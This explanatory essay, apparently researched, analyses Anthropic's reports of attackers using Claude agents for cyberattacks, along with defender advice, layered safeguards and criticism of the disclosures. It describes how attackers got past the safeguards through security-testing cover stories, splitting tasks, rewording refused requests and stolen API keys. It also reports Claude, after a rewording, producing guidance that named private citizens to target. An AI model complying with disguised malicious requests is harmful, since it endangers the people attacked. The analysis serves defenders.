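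The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are a better basis for judging the pace of change than Klein's leading examples, because they include many users whose misuse was less dramatic. The accounts' risk scores rose over the year, but the median user applied AI to 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Ordinary misuse therefore seems to have changed more slowly than the misuse in Klein's examples.

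Klein also said in the keynote that 48% of the malicious actors Anthropic tracked between July 2025 and February 2026 got "meaningful capability uplift" from AI, according to Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute in *The Summit Confirmed What We Already Knew (But Hoped Wasn't True)*. Without a figure for an earlier period, it is unclear whether that share was rising. Lee also wrote that the median attacker was "automating" 16 techniques from start to finish. That overstates the finding, because the study counted a technique whenever someone used AI for it, including for help writing code.

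On the other hand, Anthropic's cases could understate the pace, because the most capable attackers may use models Anthropic cannot observe. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out that the company caught GTG-1002 only because the group used Anthropic's platform.

The best evidence of change is the spread of agent-run attacks to different kinds of attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic had one case with GTG-1002's level of autonomy. Ten months later, it described several unconnected attackers using agents in similar ways, including criminal groups and a lone activist. Some may have started earlier without being noticed, so the dates don't reliably show how fast these attacks spread. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, so the spread did not depend on access to them.

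## What should defenders do, and do the reports help them?

The main advice to defenders in Anthropic's August 2025 video is to automate more of their response. According to the transcript on Hugging Face, one speaker said that in the extortion case Claude Code could break in, find the valuable data and copy it out before a person had time to review an alert. Another said "you need essentially AI to protect against AI" and questioned the usual arrangement, in which software raises an alert and someone on a 24-hour shift decides what to do.

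Klein was just as urgent in the April 2026 keynote, telling the audience that the landscape "has changed today". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute left the summit with a similar view. He wrote that most incident response is designed for attacks that unfold over weeks, but that attackers now "operate in seconds".

### Can a person respond in time?

The argument is that defenders have to respond faster than an attacker can steal the data. After the first suspicious action, and before the attacker finishes copying out the data, the defender's software has to raise an alert, someone has to notice it and work out what it means, and then someone has to cut off the attacker's access.

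Anthropic's published times, including those for GTG-1002, are in hours. In September 2026, it reported breaches completed in two to three hours. In one, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Lee's figure of "seconds" may be right for individual actions, but not for a whole break-in.

Suppose a theft takes three hours (all the numbers here are invented). A bank with a night shift might get an alert after 15 minutes, leave it in a queue for 30 and spend 45 investigating and locking the account. That takes 90 minutes in total, so the staff can still stop the theft, but they would be too late if it took one hour. A small charity whose IT contractor reads the alerts the next morning would be too late in both cases, and would be too late to stop many human attackers as well.

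The speaker in the video also said that an agent can do more things at once than people could keep up with. This is a problem inside one network, where dozens of simultaneous alerts would lengthen the queue. But attacking 30 organisations in parallel doesn't shorten the time any one of them has to respond, so it would mostly be a problem for security companies that monitor many customers.

So the argument is strongest for organisations with few or no security staff, which are also the least able to act on it. In the video's example, the attacker got into a church's network through its VPN, the software that lets staff connect from outside. One speaker said a church probably wouldn't have an automated defence. It probably wouldn't have anyone to set one up or notice its mistakes either. Realistically, a church would have to get automated protection from its email provider or a company that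 manages security for it.

Anthropic's November 2025 advice is clearly meant for larger organisations. The company suggested that security teams experiment with using AI to detect threats, assess vulnerabilities and respond to incidents, and learn what works in their own environment.

The timing argument also supports automation more than it supports AI. An ordinary rule can lock an account that suddenly downloads thousands of files. AI might be better at telling a thief from an accountant closing the books, which matters because a mistaken lock could stop a hospital's staff from working. Requiring a person to approve every automated decision isn't much of a solution. Lee wrote that a person is "decoration" if they approve 50 decisions a minute.

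Defenders can't respond quickly to an attack that triggers no alert, and the suspected Russian group's agents rebuilt its malware to avoid triggering one. Prevention doesn't depend on responding faster than the attacker. The extortionist chose organisations that used a particular type of VPN, and either had passwords for it or hoped to guess them, so a second login check might have protected the church however fast Claude worked. Anthropic found that the attacks in its September report relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Guru and colleagues also advised organisations to fix flaws sooner after finding them.

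Two other suggestions don't require a large security team. Ismael Valenzuela, another speaker at the SANS summit, recommended decoys, such as a fake server name that leads an agent astray. Decoys could plausibly work, since Claude often overstated its findings for GTG-1002, but Lee's account of the talk doesn't mention any test of them. In September, Anthropic recommended that companies guard their AI keys, the codes that give their software access to a model, as carefully as any other important password. Attackers who steal a key can sell it or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from the owner.

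### Why Anthropic does not block all security work

Many requests about hacking are dual use, meaning they could help a defender or an attacker. A company testing its website's security has to look for ways to break in, so its questions to Claude may look just like an attacker's. The speakers in the August 2025 video gave this as the reason for not making Claude refuse the whole subject. One described web developers who found a strange file on a server and asked Claude about it. Claude identified it as malware and guided them through the clean-up.

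The speakers also cited a shortage of security workers, which one put at around half a million. Capable agents could fill some of that gap. They would most help organisations like the church, which can't hire a specialist. A blanket ban would hurt such organisations more than a company with its own experts.

Anthropic tries to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones in several layers. It trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to detect misuse and try to stop it. It also runs rules, separately from the conversation, that check prompts for suspicious text, and it checks for warning signs when someone signs up for an account. The company shares information about malicious users with governments and other technology companies, including internet and email addresses that those companies can use to find the same people on their own platforms.

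Using the layers together makes sense because each has a known weakness. The extortionist got past both Claude's training and later defences with a cover story about security testing, and GTG-1002's separate tasks each looked legitimate. Stolen AI keys get around the checks on new accounts because the account belongs to a real customer. A lone hacktivist in the September report ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

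Guru and colleagues described several newer safeguards in June 2026. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, as they arrive. Riskier dual-use work goes through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders keep using the models. The company is also developing ways to detect patterns that don't show up in any single request, such as an agent carrying out a long series of steps without human involvement.

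Verification is a sensible answer to dual use because it relies on who is asking as well as what they ask. But it probably favours people who can show an employer or a track record, and the web developer with a strange file may have neither. Attackers also have a reason to steal verified accounts, and Anthropic reported in September that some groups were already trying to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes.

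Detecting patterns across requests may matter more than blocking individual ones. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work across smaller sessions. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a report until the user reworded the request. It then produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target.

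Detection gets harder when customers don't want Anthropic to keep their data. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that the company had introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention. Without stored conversations, investigators presumably have much less to review afterward, so the monitoring has to catch more misuse as it happens.

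### Klein's remarks on Claude Mythos

As of April 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos but not released it to the public. SiliconANGLE reported that Klein described the model only briefly to the SANS audience, saying it was very good at finding vulnerabilities and chaining them together. He told organisations to "rethink what your risk picture looks like now" and mentioned a trade-off that Anthropic had to balance.

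Attackers can chain flaws together, which is a good reason to rethink how risk is assessed. Suppose one flaw reveals the password of a minor account, and another lets any account holder become an administrator. A company that ranks flaws one at a time might leave both for next month, but together they give an outsider control of the system. Skilled attackers have always looked for such combinations. If a model makes them easier to find, leaving a long list of minor flaws unfixed becomes less safe.

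The trade-off was presumably between helping defenders and helping attackers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic was studying its most capable model's offensive capabilities before releasing it widely. Klein also promised that Anthropic would be transparent and hoped other AI companies would be too.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the restricted release made Anthropic's claims harder to check. She objected that the company had provided neither a false-positive rate nor a comparison with existing automated tools. Both would matter to a defender, because if 90 of every 100 reported flaws were false, a small team could spend weeks checking them, and an older tool might find the ten real ones anyway.

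Outsiders got a better chance to test the technology in June, when Anthropic publicly released its first Mythos-class model. But the Trump administration soon restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly in part because of concerns about Chinese access. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, which they said weakened American defences. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis.

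### The dispute over the November 2025 report

Critics of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 mostly complained that defenders could not use it or check it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that it had no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attacker, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that defenders can search for in their systems. According to CyberScoop, he also wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained no actionable intelligence.

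Beaumont was right about the indicators. The report explains how the attack worked stage by stage, but a company could not use it to find out whether GTG-1002 had been in its network. His point about existing detections weakens Anthropic's claim that defenders face a fundamental change, but only partly, because a detection only helps an organisation that has installed it and responds to the alert in time.

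Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he told CyberScoop, adding that Anthropic did not want to share them with the general public. Anthropic also said it had notified affected organisations where appropriate.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic gave defenders nothing. A large security company can use private indicators to protect thousands of customers, including some that have never heard of GTG-1002. But an organisation outside these arrangements couldn't search its own records for them. Klein did not tell CyberScoop why Anthropic kept the indicators private. Publishing them might have exposed victims or shown the attackers how Anthropic tracked them, though the group already knew from the bans that it had been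 caught.

In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender said that the report made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence. Private sharing does even less to answer this criticism. Companies that received the indicators could check some of the claims, but everyone else would have to rely on Anthropic unless a recipient published its findings.

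Indicators would not have settled the most disputed claim, because an internet address can link an intrusion to a group but can't show whether Claude did 80% of the work or 20%. To judge that, outsiders would need the sort of material Jen Easterly asked for, including prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Anthropic could have shown some of this material to an independent investigator without publishing it.

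Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* was more favourable. It argued that the disclosure mattered because only AI companies can see enough of how attackers use their models, but that Anthropic should ideally have mapped the attack to a framework such as MITRE ATT&CK. Anthropic did much of that in the June 2026 study.

Other critics questioned the company's motives. In a Semafor opinion piece, *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, Jones (2025) argued that the disclosure made Claude look more capable than its Chinese rivals and Anthropic look like the industry's leader on safety. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent supporter of open models, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

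Jones also acknowledged that vague disclosures can backfire. LeCun's charge has less support in the report, which calls for better safeguards and more sharing between companies but not for restrictions on open models. The report could benefit the company and still be true. The company's possible motives are a reason to ask for more evidence, which Beaumont and Zugec were already doing.

### What changed in September 2026

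Anthropic's September 2026 report answered much of Beaumont's criticism. It included indicators for most of the hacking groups, such as internet addresses, domain names and the Telegram channels that attackers used. It also listed the reusable instructions attackers had written for their agents. Martin reported that security experts had largely welcomed the report, and contrasted its indicators and detailed analysis with similar reporting from OpenAI.

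Part of the Russian case also had outside support from Microsoft, which in July had published its own investigation of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks and linked them to a part of the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. This makes it much easier to believe that the attacks happened and that Anthropic identified the right group, but the evidence for what Claude did in them still comes from Anthropic.

The indicators may not stay useful for long. The same Russian group used disposable servers and kept changing its malware, so a defender who searches only for the published traces could miss its next attack. The indicators are more useful for finding past break-ins. Descriptions of behaviour should stay useful longer. For example, the group often stole access to email accounts by abusing a legitimate way of signing in with a code, which a company can restrict if its staff don't need it.

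The missing figures on overall misuse are a problem for anyone setting a security budget. An organisation can learn from the report how an agent-run attack works, but not whether such attacks are common enough to justify spending on AI-based response before, say, replacing an old VPN. Even a yearly count of banned accounts by type of misuse would help a little.

Anthropic has no obvious commercial reason to publish much more. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, worried that press coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that Anthropic had found and stopped the misuse. He warned that companies will stop making such disclosures if nobody rewards or requires them.

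### When attackers move to other models

Anthropic's safeguards apply only to its own models, and Klein acknowledged to Sabin that some attackers switch to open-source ones. A ban can still slow an operation down if the other model is less capable or the attacker has to rebuild tools around it, but this effect shrinks as open models improve.

Mali's surveillance system, which was meant to monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards, shows a different limit. According to Anthropic's report, Claude helped build the platform, which ran on local models, although Sabin's account could suggest that the government switched to other models after the ban. The ban ended Claude's engineering help, but the state intelligence service already had the software.
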